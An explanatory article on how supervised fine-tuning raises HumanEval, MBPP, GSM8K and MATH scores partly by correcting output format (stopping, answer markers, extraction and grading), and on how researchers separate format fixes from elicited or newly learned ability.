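# How Supervised Fine-Tuning Raises Code and Math Benchmark Scores Through Output Format

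## How a code or math benchmark turns a model's text into a score

A language model benchmark consists of a fixed set of problems and a program that scores the model's answers. On a code benchmark, the model writes a short program, which the scorer runs against tests. On a math benchmark, the model writes a solution, and the scorer compares its final answer with a reference answer. The score is the percentage of answers the scorer marks correct, and most readers take it as a measure of how well the model can program or do mathematics.

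Several automatic steps turn the model's text into that percentage, and a correct solution can be lost at any of them. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot solve the problems, or that it solves some of them but writes the solutions in a form the scorer does not count. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the further training of a model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give, often corrects the form of a model's answers, which raises the score even if the model has not learned any more mathematics.

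### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained on instructions and answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model wrote "George W. Bush", which is correct, and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the 2009 calendar. A human reader would mark this response correct, but a program that compares the whole response with the string "George W. Bush" would mark it wrong.

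Besides running on, a base model may repeat the question, ask a second one, or write both sides of a conversation, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. These are all plausible ways for a document to continue. He says the first stage of training supplies most of the model's knowledge and skill, and later training mainly changes how the model selects and presents them. He treats this as a useful simplification, since SFT can also teach narrow facts and skills. A gain from SFT therefore isn't necessarily a gain in presentation.

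An SFT dataset holds pairs of a prompt P and a response R, and training raises the probability of each response token given the prompt and the tokens of the response so far. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

L = − [ Σᵢ Σⱼ log p( rᵢⱼ | Pᵢ, rᵢ₁, …, rᵢ₍ⱼ₋₁₎ ) ] / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

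where rᵢⱼ is the j-th token of the i-th response and |Rᵢ| is the number of tokens in that response. The sums run over response tokens only. Prompt tokens supply context and contribute nothing to the loss, an arrangement that practitioners call masking the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the ordinary reason for it: the model should learn to produce the assistant's reply, and a loss on the user's words wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts.

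Masking the prompt is conventional but may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, and the conventional setting never gave the best average over their five benchmarks. The best weights beat it by about 6.5% in relative terms. Some of that margin probably reflects selection, since the same benchmarks were used to pick the best of 35 settings and to measure its lead. Not everyone masks the prompt. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, one of the early fine-tuning experiments on math problems, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) computed the loss over all tokens, including the question.

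SFT also teaches a model when to stop, because the loss includes the end token, a special symbol that halts generation and normally closes each training response. Suppose the right response is "72" followed by the end token, and a base model gives "72" a probability of 0.9 and the end token a probability of 0.05. The two terms of the loss are then −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. Nearly all the loss comes from the end token, so training on this example mostly teaches the model to stop and teaches it little about the arithmetic, which it could already do.

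An accident at Baidu showed what happens when the end token carries no loss, though it occurred in continued pre-training (more next-token training on ordinary documents) and not in SFT. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, found that their model had improved on nearly every benchmark but had fallen from 47.27 to 25.14 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The end tokens were in the data, but the training code had masked their loss. When the team restored that loss and changed nothing else, BBH rose to 66.44. On the 5,545 BBH questions they audited, the text that reached the grader began with the right answer 69.25% of the time before the repair and 69.31% after it. The grader accepted 37.34% of those correct openings before the repair and 99.69% after it. So the model reached the right answer about as often as before, but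 had learned to stop after giving it. HumanEval, a code benchmark, also rose, from 32.32 to 42.07, though the audit covered only BBH.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on output format comes from two code benchmarks and two math benchmarks, all of which date from 2021.

HumanEval contains 164 Python problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote them by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because the code that models train on already includes solutions to many public problems. For each HumanEval problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a docstring, a comment that describes what the function should do, often with sample inputs and outputs. The model writes the body, which must pass a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average.

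MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) has 974 tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues collected from crowdworkers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Each task has a description, usually one sentence long, and three tests written as Python assert statements. The model writes the whole function. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 tasks for testing and 374 for fine-tuning.

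GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and have whole-number answers. The test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Skywork-Math* (2024). MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, and their answers may be fractions, roots, intervals or polynomials. Each reference solution puts its final answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX typesetting command.

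These tests no longer separate the strongest models, but they are still used on weaker ones. Li and colleagues ran all four on checkpoints during pre-training. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026) scored a model of 0.7 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps—or One*. Small models and base models are also the most likely to get the output format wrong.

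### One problem on its way to a score

In a GSM8K problem reproduced in the documentation for Oumi, an open-source training library, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out how many she sold altogether. The reference solution calculates 24 for May, adds 48 and 24, and ends with "#### 72". Every GSM8K reference solution gives the final number on the last line after four hash signs. Whether a model gets credit for 72 depends on five steps: the prompt, the sampling, the stop rule, the extractor and the grader.

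The evaluator first puts the problem in a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the problem and sometimes an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the problem, which suits base models well because they can continue the pattern. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large evaluation suite from 2022, uses eight examples by default for MATH, with a setting for whether they include full solutions or only answers. Full solutions encourage the model to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final answer. An instruction can have the same effect. Oumi's version of the Natalia problem includes an instruction to think step by step and put the final answer after "####". Without that instruction or any examples, nothing in the prompt specifies the hash signs. The model may write "Natalia sold 72 clips altogether", which is correct but which a strict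 scorer will mark wrong.

Code prompts can also leave out details. Some MBPP tasks expect an unusual function signature, such as one that takes a list and its length as separate arguments, and others are ambiguous. After Austin and colleagues edited the wording, signatures and tests of such tasks, the same model's few-shot score on 100 tasks found in both the original and edited versions rose from 63% to 79%.

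The model then generates its response by sampling. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampler picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the sampler picks an unlikely token; at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Cobbe and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models on a single sample at temperature 0, while Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples per task at 0.5. The evaluator also limits the number of tokens, to 400 in the GSM8K experiments. A model that explains each step at length can correctly work out that 48 + 24 = 72 but reach the limit before it writes the last line, leaving the scorer without a final answer to check.

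Generation ends when the model emits its end token, exhausts the budget, or meets a stop rule. Base models badly need stop rules. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*, observe that models without instruction tuning often produce the correct code and then continue with irrelevant text. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues stopped the model at any new line beginning with "class", "def", "if", "print" or a comment sign, since it would otherwise go on to write more functions. This rule can stop the model too early. If a correct solution places a helper function below the main one, the helper is lost and the code crashes. Gong and colleagues describe a similar problem with a rule that keeps only the first line and so discards a correct expression that spans several. If generation stops too late on the Natalia problem, a base model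 may write "#### 72", then invent and solve another word problem and finish on a different number.

Whether the extra problem does any harm depends on the extractor, the part of the scoring program that picks the answer out of the text. Oumi's GSM8K extractor has a strict mode that searches for four hash signs, a space and a number, and takes the last match, so the invented problem's answer would replace 72. If there is no match, the extractor returns nothing, and a comment in the code says that "this also tests the formatting of the model". A dollar sign before the number, or asterisks to set it in bold, are enough to prevent a match. Oumi uses this code to compute rewards in reinforcement learning, where a developer may well want to penalise bad formatting. In a benchmark, the same strictness makes formatting affect a score that people read as a measure of arithmetic.

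MATH needs a more elaborate search because its answers can contain more than digits. Hendrycks and colleagues extract the answer from inside \boxed{}. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), which evaluates a new sampling method on a 500-problem subset of MATH, requires the response to end with "The final answer is" followed by the answer, and captures the text after that phrase. As printed, its search pattern stops at the first full stop, so it would cut 3.5 to 3. *Skywork-Math* reports that different extraction rules shift accuracy on MATH by up to 5%.

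Finally, the grader compares the extracted string or number with the reference answer, which is 72 for the Natalia problem. It accepts "72.0" if it compares numbers, but not if it compares only strings. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues ignore spaces, allow units to be present or absent, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. They believe these rules cover nearly all equivalent forms. *Min-k Sampling* normalises both answers and compares them as strings, then as decimal numbers if the strings differ. This grader could still reject 1/√2 when the reference is √2/2, unless the normaliser rewrites one as the other.

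For code, the grader runs tests instead of comparing strings, so the score depends on the quality of the tests. Austin and colleagues found MBPP tasks whose reference function converts a decimal to a whole number before returning it. The tests expect the whole number, so a function that returns the exact value fails. Reference answers in math benchmarks can be wrong too. When Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve a sample of GSM8K problems, the contractors disagreed on 1.7% of them. Grading can also be too lenient, because a math solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning earns full credit.

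### Several samples per problem: pass@k

A single sample per problem gives a noisy score, and it cannot show what a model manages in several attempts. Code benchmarks therefore often report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. Evaluators could draw exactly k samples and look, but the result would vary a great deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass the tests, and compute

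pass@k = average over all problems of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k samples, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that k samples, taken at random from the n, all fail.

If 3 of 10 samples for a problem pass (n = 10, c = 3), the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 for k = 1 and 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, for k = 5. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives about 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex-S, which they fine-tuned first on public code and then on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 77.5% with at least one passing solution among 100 samples.

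Faults in the pipeline affect the score because c counts the samples that passed, not the samples that were correct. If six of the ten programs were correct but a faulty stop rule broke three of them, pass@1 would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, while pass@5 would fall only from 1 to 0.92. A fault that breaks every sample makes the score zero at any k.

### Which step changed?

Li and colleagues put the whole arrangement into one expression:

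score = M(D, π, δ, ρ, f) + ε

Here D is the set of problems, π the prompt, δ the sampling and stopping, ρ the extraction and grading, f the model, and ε the remaining noise; M is the procedure that combines them. The formula is meant as a reminder, not for calculation. In a clean comparison, SFT changes only f, but in practice evaluators often give the tuned model a different prompt too. Even so, f affects the score only through the text it generates, which is subject to δ and ρ.

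If the Natalia problem is marked wrong before SFT and right afterwards, the model may have learned to halve 48 and add the result to 48. Or it may have done the sum correctly all along and learned to put four hash signs before the answer or to stop after it. The benchmark adds one point either way, so a higher score after SFT doesn't show which step of the pipeline changed.

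## What counts as output format and what counts as new capability

SFT can turn a failed problem into a solved one by getting the model to follow an output convention, bringing out an ability it already had, or giving it an ability it lacked. An evaluator can often tell which of these happened by asking what else, besides SFT, would have let the base model solve the problem.

A score gain comes from output format if the base model's response already contained the right solution and would have been marked correct with a better stop rule, extractor or grader. Researchers can check this by reading or rescoring the old responses, without running the model again.

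The change is elicitation if the old response was wrong however it was read, but the base model can produce correct responses with a different prompt, within a feasible number of samples, or after training too light to have taught it the missing skill.

The model has gained a new ability if none of those remedies works and the model solves the problem only after training that supplied what was missing. This conclusion is always provisional, because someone may later find a prompt that works without the training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can get the same score before training whether it has a latent ability or lacks the ability entirely.

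"Feasible" and "too light" are loose terms, and some cases turn on them.

### Three hard cases

"Natalia sold 72 clips altogether" gives the right answer and lacks only the expected marker. But a rescorer that accepts 72 anywhere in the text would also give credit to a response that lists 24, 72 and 96, which rewards the model for listing numbers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a worse variant. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer in order to correct it, so a base model may answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. An extractor that takes the first letter records C as the answer despite the correction. A fair rescoring rule therefore has to specify which candidate answer counts, and the evaluator should set the rule before looking at the reference answers.

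Suppose a model answers 96 when it replies at once, but gives the correct answer, 72, when it writes out the steps. No extractor can find 72 in the short reply, so the error isn't one of convention. If an instruction or a few worked examples are enough to bring out the steps, the model already had the ability and the change is elicitation. If only training brings them out, researchers dispute whether that training instils a habit of writing or a new ability. Even a plain layout rule may affect reasoning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote many of their training responses in the same pattern, acknowledging the question and then answering it. They found that this consistency generally improved the model, and suspected that it helped the model form a chain of thought. If so, a convention about how to open a reply can change the answer, and rescoring old responses would miss the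 effect.

The hardest case is a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. Pythia-160M, a very small base model, solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one sample per problem, but solved 57% at least once in 10,000 samples. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) would count the whole 57% as potential, because it treats pass@k as a measure of how far reinforcement learning could go. Such training can strengthen a correct solution only if sampling first produces one.

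Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem with a success rate above zero, however small. One of their test sets consists of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Guessing among 30 equally likely values would score about 97% with 100 samples. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Their experiments concern reinforcement learning and start from a model that was already tuned, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over five kinds of math problem, this starting model got at least a fifth of its samples right on 14.94% of the problems, and at least four fifths right on only 1.10%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), also on reinforcement learning, recommends a k between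 2 and 32 for much the same reason.

A rare success is better evidence of ability on code than on math, because a small whole number is easy to guess but a program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck. Some of the 57% on MATH probably comes from lucky guesses. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tried scored zero on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples.

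Picking one sample out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). For a single known problem, you could store those bits, for instance as the random seed that produces the right solution, but that seed wouldn't help with the next problem. A model whose success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in two on problems it has never seen has learned a general way of choosing. That looks more like a new ability than an old one, unless the improvement took very little training.

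### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* makes the best-known claim that a base model needs very little fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". It also holds that alignment, their word for the later training that fits a model to its users, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model well.

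"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the fine-tuned model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, in 65%. The result is impressive for so little data, but human preference is only indirect evidence about scores on benchmarks like GSM8K, which give no credit for a well-written response with the wrong final answer.

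The hypothesis also caused confusion because it leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. Nearly any gain in math can fit the hypothesis if a chain of thought counts as a format, but many such gains are evidence against it if a chain of thought doesn't count. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting confusion in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Some supporters pointed out that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, others that changing a few parameters is enough, and others that a good prompt can work without any training. It was unclear whether these were the same claim. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that scores should level off after a few examples, and objected that they often keep rising with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*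 (2025) criticizes earlier studies for showing only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, without establishing how much of alignment is superficial.

### Task complexity: the length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with a length. A task T consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a function that scores the outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

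C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

(Here δ is a target score, not the sampling and stopping settings for which Li and colleagues used the letter.) The program has to be self-contained. One that solves 90% of grade-school word problems needs some way to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. A second quantity allows the program to use a model's weights, θ:

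C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

P_θ is the program P with access to those weights. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task at that score:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In terms of these lengths, the hypothesis is that for many tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ) is high, but C(T_δ | θ) is low for a pre-trained model, even at a fairly high δ.

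No general method can compute the shortest program, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

- A data program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself does the compressing, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for text to which it gives probability p, so examples that the model already finds likely take up little space.
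- A parameter program contains the weights of an adapter, a small add-on to the model that the researchers have trained beforehand.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and leaves the model's weights alone.

The length includes the Python script and the stored data or weights, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

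With an empty prompt, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Short programs took some of them much higher:

| Base model | Program length | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | 5 million bits (about 625 kilobytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

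The script takes up most of the 4,358-bit program. The shortest scripts for data and prompt programs are 2,832 and 3,704 bits long, which leaves fewer than 200 bytes for the examples or the prompt. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so nearly everything Olmo3 32B needed to score 72.2% must have been in its weights already. The researchers also tried their methods on an Olmo3 7B network with random weights, and their best score was 1.1%.

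SmolLM3 is a less clear case. The base model reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a full copy of its three billion weights at 16 bits each. After post-training, which covers SFT and any stages that follow it, the model reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes good scores reachable and post-training makes them reachable with short programs. That is reasonable for scores up to 58.4%. The remaining 24 points are harder to attribute, because no program they tried brought the base model above that score. The post-training data also included questions derived from the GSM8K training set, and the developers had trained SmolLM3 on another 3.2 trillion tokens between the end of the first training stage and post-training.

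The definition settles part of the old dispute. Using few examples, few parameters or good prompts are all ways of writing a short program, so their lengths can be compared. In general, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, data programs in the middle and adapters at the longest. Supporters and critics can also both be right, since 151 kilobytes may be enough for 78.4% while a higher score takes far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same curves to argue against *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which counts as superficial only what a model can do after its output layer is retrained. On GSM8K, that method gave Olmo3 7B neither short programs nor high scores, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what retraining one layer can achieve.

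Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for how short a program must be to count as "superficial", and declined to choose one. Their program lengths are upper limits, so shorter programs may exist. They also had no good way to estimate C(T_δ), the program length without a model, so I(T_δ; θ) is defined but not measured.

A low task complexity shows that the model needed little added information, but that information need not concern format. An instruction to use four hash signs is about as long as an instruction to think step by step, although the first corrects a convention and the second elicits reasoning. And 151 kilobytes of plain text is about 25,000 words, enough to contain a fair amount of mathematics.

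### Measuring what a training run adds

Donoway and colleagues also count bits, but they count them during training. Before each training example, they record how many bits the current model would need to encode the right response. They then subtract the average number that the finished model needs for a new example, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓ_i − L_test(θ*) over the training examples, where ℓ_i is the number of bits needed to encode example i using the model just before it trains on that example, and L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to encode a new example using the finished model. Suppose the first 10 of 1,000 examples take 8 bits each, the other 990 take 2 bits each, and a new example also takes 2 bits with the finished model. The EDL is then 10 × 6 = 60 bits. Random labels give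 an EDL of about zero, because nothing the model learns from them carries over to new examples.

Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing ability, and to rise for a while if training teaches a new one. Learning a format can obscure this difference. A language model quickly learns to write "The answer is X" instead of "X", so the EDL per example can drop early even in a run that later teaches a new skill. Someone who stopped early could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise scoring only the answer tokens or normalising the outputs first. They base their account of format on a deliberately simple model and warn that format and capability are more entangled in real training.

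Experiments in this line of work fit the idea that eliciting a skill a model already has takes little information. When Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand, a later task that relied on it took 10 to 100 times less information to learn. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a base model and its fully fine-tuned version. A hundred parameters can't hold much mathematics but might well hold a habit such as stopping after the answer, so this result is compatible with a change of convention as well as with elicitation.

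### When the test demands something else as well

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with children, who may fail a test of reasoning because they don't understand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested a task demand, and tested whether it hurts weaker models more. One problem asks for the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when the two together cost $13. The more demanding version required the model to write out an answer. The less demanding one checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct answer, $1.50, than to the tempting wrong one. They made similar comparisons for number patterns, word prediction and grammar. Models generally did better when the demands were lower, and the gap was largest for models with fewer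 parameters or less training.

Chance may account for part of the gap, since a model guessing at random still picks the better of two options about half the time. Still, if the result holds in the same direction on GSM8K or HumanEval, which Hu and Frank did not test, a strict output format makes small base models look further behind large ones than they are, and SFT on that format will help the small models more.

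Hu and Frank distinguish a test with fewer side demands from an easier test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, while an instruction to put the result inside \boxed{} adds a side demand. Whether something counts as a side demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. Reading a story about hair clips is a side demand if GSM8K is meant to measure arithmetic, but part of the skill if it is meant to measure solving word problems.

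### Does a base model try to answer correctly?

Chan and colleagues have a more basic objection to testing base models for reasoning. Pre-training optimises a model to produce likely text, whether or not the text is correct, so they consider both the model's right and wrong conclusions by-products.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a logic test. One kind of prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, adds that Ann had lunch, and ends with "Therefore,". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. The other kind adds instead that Sam made dinner, which does not imply that Ann had lunch. A model that copies whichever half of the first sentence has not yet been repeated will be right on the first kind and wrong on the second. Chan and colleagues ran 7,600 prompts of each kind on 13 base models, and most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the unrepeated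 half.

When a base model fails a problem, an evaluator can't be sure whether it couldn't solve the problem or wasn't answering it. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. It also makes gains harder to interpret, since part of the score increase after SFT may come from the model merely starting to answer the question.

An evaluator can prompt a base model so that the correct answer is the likely continuation. In a few-shot prompt, every worked example ends in a right answer, so the most plausible way to continue the document is with another one. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) offers some support for relying on these answers. Across 90 fine-tuned models, performance correlated significantly with the few-shot performance of their base models. For tasks normally scored by accuracy, the study replaced exact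 matching with a flexible similarity measure, which should have reduced the effect of format faults. The correlation would be hard to explain if a base model's answers had no bearing on what it can do.

Chan and colleagues accept that base model scores are a useful guide to later performance. They doubt that few-shot prompts remove the confound, because the model may only be imitating surface features of the examples, such as their format. That imitation helps an evaluator who wants to know how much of a score was lost to format, because the examples show the model the hash signs and where to stop without giving it the answer to a new problem with thousands of possible answers. Consistently correct few-shot answers to such problems are therefore good evidence of ability. Wrong answers are weaker evidence of inability, because the model may still have been continuing a document in which the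 answer happened to be wrong.

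## Code benchmarks: echoed prompts, missing endings and code fences

Python won't run a file with a syntax error anywhere in it, so on a code benchmark a stray sentence after a correct function fails the problem just as a wrong algorithm would. Base models and tuned models both write stray text, but of different kinds, so the rules for cleaning up outputs can determine which of them scores higher.

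### One correct function in five outputs

Problem 31 of HumanEval asks for a test of whether a number is prime. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) reprint it in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. The prompt is

```python
def is_prime(n):
    """Return true if a given number is prime, and false otherwise."""
```

and this body solves it:

```python
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for k in range(2, n - 1):
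        if n % k == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

A plain runner pastes the model's output below the prompt, adds the tests and runs the result. Here are five invented outputs that all contain this body. (A Markdown fence is a line of three backticks, often followed by the name of a programming language, that tells a web page to display the text below it as code.)

| Output | Plain runner | What rescues it |
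|---|---|---|
| `def is_prime(n):` and the docstring again, then the body | Passes | Nothing needed |
| The body, then `Exercise 2: Write a function that reverses a list.` | Fails | Cutting the output after the function |
| The body without the four spaces before `if n < 2:` | Fails | Putting the spaces back |
| The body between two Markdown fences | Fails | Keeping only the text between the fences |
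| `Here is the solution:`, then the body, then `This tries every divisor.` | Fails | Telling lines of code from lines of prose |

The echoed prompt passes because Python allows a function that contains only a docstring. The original prompt defines an `is_prime` that does nothing, and the repeated version then replaces it. The stop rule that Chen and colleagues used for HumanEval can make the echo fail. It stops generation at a new line beginning with "def", which the output contains if the model writes a blank line before repeating the prompt. Only the empty function then reaches the tests. An echo also fails if the model repeats the task as ordinary words outside a docstring, because Python can't parse them.

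Extra text after the function is harmless if it is another complete function, but a function cut off at the token limit breaks the whole file. The stop rule would catch the start of a new function but miss "Exercise 2", because that line doesn't begin with any of the words that trigger the rule.

Evaluation code sometimes removes the indentation itself. Stripping whitespace from both ends of an output also deletes the four spaces before the first line. This is easy to repair if the other lines keep their indentation. If every line starts at the left margin, the extractor has to supply part of the program's logic by placing `return True` either after the loop or inside it. Placing it inside would make the function classify 9 as prime.

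### Why base models run on, and what fine-tuning changes

A base model keeps generating text after `return True` because another function, a test or the next textbook exercise usually follows in its training documents. It may repeat the question because worksheets and forum replies often do. Gong and colleagues describe an extreme case, CodeGen, a family of code models that have no way to signal the end of an output.

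SFT teaches the model to stop and also makes it less likely to echo the prompt, because the training responses normally open with an answer and, with the prompt masked, the model isn't trained to write questions. NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a family of Korean and English models, describes a typical set-up of this kind.

When NAVER Cloud tested base models on factual questions, it accepted any output that began with a correct answer, to avoid penalizing models for continuing past it. A code benchmark can ignore extra text only if it has a rule for where the program ends.

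In 2024, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how small a change can make a base model answer requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, they left the weights of Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, as they were and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three hand-written rules:

- The score of the end token rises steadily through the response, reaching 15i/250 at token i, up to token 250.
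- A few tokens carry a fixed penalty. One is "<", with a score of −4, which opens the markers around the turns in a chat prompt. Others are words such as "I" and "should", which the model used to hedge.
- Every token that has already appeared in the response gets a score of −1.5.

For each possible next token w after the text x, the combined model multiplies two probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

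Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. p_rules is computed from the exponentials of the scores, so a score of s multiplies a token's weight by eˢ relative to a token with a score of zero. At token 100, the end token has a score of 6, which multiplies its weight by about 400. If the base model gave it a probability of 0.1%, the first rule alone would raise that to about 29%.

A language model then compared the responses with those of a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and preferred the rule-based responses about 24% of the time. Base models without the rules won less than 10% of such comparisons, while two equally good models would each win half. The three rules therefore recovered a fair part of the gain from SFT, but far from all of it.

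The test used general requests, not code, and the third rule would work badly for code. The body of `is_prime` needs `n` and `return` three times each. For this reason, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), whose *CodeTransBenchmark* tests translation between programming languages, did not penalise repeated tokens.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on responses alone, with the instructions removed, gave win rates above 40%. A model fine-tuned only on grade-school math problems still answered a request for tiramisu with a normal-looking recipe. Training on one narrow task can change how a model answers unrelated requests. If a model's HumanEval score rises after SFT on math, the model may have learned to give an answer and stop without learning anything about programming.

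An echo doesn't always lower the score. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues, 2025) describes echoes from masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. On MBPP, the worked examples in the prompt end with the marker "[DONE]", and the scorer ignores whatever comes after it. The models easily repeated their instructions in the blanks after the marker, before they had finished the answer in front of it.

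One of the models, Dream 7B Base, took about 102 steps at one token per step to produce answers of about 50 tokens, so roughly half its work went into text that the scorer discarded. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues made it fill the blanks in blocks of 64, it took about 65 steps and accuracy stayed at 58.8%. They do not report how many echoes there were, so it is unclear how much of the discarded text was repetition. The discarded text did not affect the score, because the stop marker worked.

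### How much clean-up alone can add

A good extractor can give a base model many of the points it would otherwise gain by learning to stop. The clearest measurements come from SAFIM, a benchmark by Gong and colleagues in which the model fills a gap in the middle of a program. Failing to stop is especially harmful here because the extra text conflicts with the code after the gap.

When the gap is a block of code, their truncation method deletes the last line of the output again and again. It stops when the remaining lines form a valid block and the code around the gap keeps its original structure. These are the percentages of blocks that five models filled correctly, before and after truncation:

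| Model | Raw output | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| CodeLLaMa-34B | 1.0 | 38.5 |
| CodeLLaMa-13B | 16.4 | 41.4 |
| InCoder-6B | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 59.7 | 60.8 |

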